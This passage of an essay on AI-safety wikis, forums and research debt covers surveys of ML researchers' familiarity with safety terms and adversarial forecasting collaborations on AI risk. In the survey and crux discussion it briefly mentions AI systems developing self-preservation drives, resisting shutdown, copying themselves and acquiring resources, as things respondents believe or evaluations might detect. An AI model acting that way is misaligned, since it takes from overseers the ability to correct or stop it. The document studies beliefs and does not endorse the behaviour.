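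Readership is hard to measure, even for the popular pages. The traffic firm Similarweb estimates that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. The site's counter shows over 83 million views for its article on Barack Obama alone. At June's rate, the whole site would need more than a year to get that many visits, and it was less than a year old. The counter therefore probably includes a lot of automated traffic. When Gooen introduced Longterm Wiki, he gave the cost of its pages but no readership figures.

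Some readers of these pages are chatbots. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, about 70 times as many. Gooen suggests asking a language model to read Longterm Wiki and summarise the relevant parts. AISafety.info's chatbot already draws its answers from a curated collection.

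A chatbot that cites its sources gives a sceptical reader a page to check, but it can also repeat the mistakes on that page without the warnings. Someone who asks for a summary of a Longterm Wiki page may get a percentage without Gooen's caution that Claude might have guessed it.

### Paying for checking

Money that used to pay for writing pages could now pay for checking them. AISafety.info's fellowships cost about $360 per published answer. If a $30 draft were good enough to start from, the remaining $330 would pay for five and a half hours of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. Few wiki pages have had that much scrutiny. The reviewer could also sign and date the page, so readers would have a named person to trust or complain to.

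Reviewers may be hard to find. Checking machine-written text for errors earns even less credit than writing an encyclopedia entry, and the people best qualified to do it have their own research to do. The ILIAD conference got useful reviews by paying for them, but its reviewers were reading new work by their colleagues, which is more interesting.

Generating pages cheaply does even less to bring in readers. The *Alignment Newsletter*'s subscribers wanted Rohin Shah's judgement about which papers mattered, and people still need a reason to visit a wiki with 676 generated pages. The wiki no longer needs an audience to attract writers, which removes half of the start-up problem, but it still needs readers to find its mistakes. Anyone who dislikes its answers can also now generate a rival wiki for a few thousand dollars.

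## What the platforms did to the field's beliefs

A wiki's answers matter only if they affect what people believe, and it is hard to show that any of these sites did. People have suggested that the platforms may have given researchers a shared vocabulary, saved them from repeating each other's work, cut them off from outsiders, or helped people who disagreed move closer to agreement.

Nobody can compare the field with a version that developed without its forums. Many LessWrong users were also probably interested in AI risk, and willing to follow long theoretical arguments, before they joined. If they are more worried than other AI researchers, reading the site may have persuaded them, or the site may just have attracted people who were already inclined to worry.

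### Shared vocabulary

Some terms that the forums and Arbital used never caught on even among alignment researchers, who use "misgeneralization" instead of Arbital's "context disaster". Others are now standard in the field, though it is less clear how far they have spread beyond it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 people who replied (about 10%) rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the share who knew at least a little about six of the eight terms, starting with the best known.

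| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 57% | 74% |
| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |

Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Markov random fields and empirical risk minimization come from ordinary machine learning.

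Most respondents knew something about the alignment problem but little about the more specialised ideas. The paper's abstract understates how many knew of instrumental convergence. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results 21% knew it well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it. Many people were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from machine learning, including Markov random fields, a textbook topic.

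Coherent extrapolated volition, the term most closely tied to Yudkowsky, was the least well known. But instrumental convergence, which LessWrong and Arbital did a lot to spread, was almost as well known as scalable oversight, which comes from machine-learning research. The survey can't show where anyone learned a term. Someone who knows instrumental convergence may have learned it from LessWrong, Bostrom's book or a lecture.

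People who knew the safety terms were also more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. It is at least as plausible that concern comes first, because worried people have more reason to read about safety. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship. Only about 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so those ten could explain much of the link between familiarity and concern.

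The survey also included a small experiment. Each person rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people got past this stage. Reading an extract for five minutes is a mild test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to read the arguments.

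Conversation may do more to change the field's beliefs. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Vael Gates describes interviewing 97 machine-learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Nearly all had submitted work to one of two leading conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates put the arguments in everyday language, and 55 of the 97 said at some point that the argument about alignment was valid. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment, and people who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept the argument. Similarly, 51% of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". The vocabulary saves specialists time, but outsiders evidently don't need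 it to understand or argue about the idea.

Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of Gates's participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. The study had no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please an interviewer they liked. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and Field published the survey in February 2025, so more AI researchers probably know these terms by now.

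### The cost of poor explanations

Gates's interviews took between 65 and 97 hours in total, and interviewing another 97 people would take about as long again. A written explanation takes the same effort to write however many people read it. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) bases its argument on this difference. If it takes *a* hours to explain an idea and each of *N* readers needs *b* hours to understand it, the total is *a* + *bN*. A writer who takes more care raises *a* once but lowers *b* for every reader.

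Suppose a good page takes ten hours longer to write than a poor one and saves each reader 15 minutes. The extra work breaks even at 40 readers. With 1,000 readers, it saves 240 hours overall.

Research debt builds up when nobody does this work. It includes ideas that a few people understand much better than anyone has explained in public. Olah and Carter think researchers rarely notice it because they expect papers to be hard to read. As a field grows, its members can no longer keep up with one another, so they specialise and the field fragments.

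Distillation is the remedy, but it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field can't hand it to less skilled people or leave it to one textbook author. Olah and Carter say many people would like to do this work but can't make a career of it, because other researchers don't treat it as a real contribution. That matches AISafety.info's experience, since most of its sustained writing came from paid fellowships and it ran short of money.

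Olah and Carter don't measure research debt. The nearest thing to a measurement for alignment is probably Lightcone's estimate of how much less time newcomers needed by 2020 than in 2017. If the estimate is right, every hundred newcomers saved at least 17,000 hours in total. But it is rough, it comes from the organisation that runs LessWrong, and it doesn't measure how well the newcomers understood what they read.

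A better measurement would be fairly easy to make. A comment on *Distillation and research debt*, an EA Forum post, mentions a study that used two versions of each paper, the original and one that an editor had improved. Someone could run a similar study for alignment by giving some newcomers the original posts on an idea and others the AISafety.info page about it, then timing and testing both groups.

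The evidence of repeated work is more anecdotal. When Gates's interviewees rejected the argument that AI systems would resist shutdown, they usually said that designers would choose an objective that avoids the problem, or that people would supervise the system. Arbital had covered similar objections years earlier, but the interviewees had apparently not seen its answers.

The same thing happens in the other direction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues.

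### Insularity

Part of the field published mainly on its own sites. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected alignment papers, forum posts and reference pages, including pages from Arbital and Stampy, and used software to group them by similarity into five clusters. Theoretical work was mostly on the Alignment Forum, while applied work mostly appeared as academic preprints. The LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research* cites another 2022 survey, in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

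A computer scientist who read only academic papers would therefore have missed much of the theory. To find out whether the theorists ignored academic papers, someone would have to count how often forum posts and papers cite each other, which Kirchner and colleagues don't do.

Academic papers show a related divide, so forums can't be the only cause. Researchers in AI ethics concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause. In a network of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, most links are within each field, and the connections between the two are fragile.

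*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) treats the forums as part of a larger system that includes career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities both build a community and produce its knowledge, and that the two processes strengthen each other. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a reading group, discovers the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

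This is a believable account of how someone could adopt a set of beliefs without spending much time with critics. But something similar could happen to an economics student, and the example can't show whether the student was responding to social pressure or to good arguments. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, the few replies didn't address its argument. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main point, and the person who had shared the paper said they hadn't written it. The exchange is too short to show how forum members judged the paper.

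There are other reasons for the field's insularity. Transformer points out that safety researchers often share funders, offices and friends, and that many of them live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Without LessWrong, many of these people might still have worked in the same few offices, although fewer of them might have met.

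The forums probably made it easier to avoid outside review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has described why safety researchers outside universities say they don't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. Some say they are too busy or don't know how to write such papers. Others say everyone they want to talk to already works with them. A forum lets these people publish quickly and get detailed comments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months.

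Krueger has warned that some of the claims LessWrong has endorsed lead established academics to dismiss its users as confident amateurs. Those academics are then less likely to read the site's better work or correct its mistakes.

### What happened when the two sides talked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice brought together people who were worried about threats to humanity and people who weren't, and recorded their estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, a tournament in 2022. Specialists discussed these threats for four months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed its estimates much. Scott Alexander suggested afterwards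 that they hadn't had enough time to think properly about AI alongside a dozen other questions.

The second attempt, in April and May 2023, covered only AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and by video. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. The figures in the table are medians, except those in the first row.

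| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts |
| Hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

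The gap between the groups shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. But three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were giving AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

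The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

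That change is small, but an average can hide large movements. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a worried person who starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, as it must be for anyone whose forecasts are consistent.

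The same rule limits how much the answer to any question can be expected to bring two people's estimates together. In an invented example, a worried person's estimate is 25% and a sceptic's is 1%, and both think a test has an even chance of finding dangerous abilities. If the test finds them, the estimates become 35% and 1.8%. If not, they become 15% and 0.2%. The gap becomes either 33.2 or 14.8 points, which averages to the original 24. For the expected gap to shrink, the two people must also disagree about how likely the test is to find dangerous abilities. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments, so they had little reason to expect those developments to narrow their disagreement.

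The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often bring up in this debate, were a weak crux for both.

Much of the disagreement was about how to think about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Alexander's panel on AI risk had arrived at much the same explanation.

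The sceptics took the risk seriously, and one of them called a 1% risk high. The groups' estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close, so they disagreed more about timing and extinction than about whether AI could go badly wrong. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found the emphasis on extinction confusing, because they thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Carlsmith's estimate also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

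The project also produced some evidence about deference. For both the sceptics and the people worried about AI risk, one highly informative question was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because when people you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something new, but it could also reflect a wish to fit in. Peers influenced the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, as well as the worried group, so deference is not limited to people who worry about AI risk.

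Another result from the 2022 tournament fits the charge of insularity better. People who were especially worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-term risks. That could happen if they talked mostly to people who agreed with them, although people in all sorts of groups assume others share their views.

The second project had only 22 participants, so it can't show what most worried or sceptical people would do. The organisers chose them for their disagreement, and the worried experts came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement. The sceptics also put in more than twice as many hours as the worried group.

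Still, the project's forecasters estimated how much the answer to each question would change people's minds, which the published dialogues did not do. Readers of MIRI's 2021 conversations can follow each person's reasoning in detail, but they have no systematic before-and-after estimates to show whether anyone changed their mind. Carlsmith and Soares could see where they differed because they put numbers on shared premises. All three exchanges located the disagreement much better than they resolved it, and the more structured ones located it more precisely.

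This may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done research with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is useful even if neither side gave up its theory.

People who haven't yet formed a view may be easier to influence. Thirty of the researchers Gates interviewed said at some point that AI would never reach broadly human abilities, but nine of them ended up giving a date for it in the same conversation. Gates had the impression that people new to the question were more likely to revise their answers. If so, a site for newcomers, such as AISafety.info, has a better chance of changing minds than a map for experts who have argued about AI risk for years.
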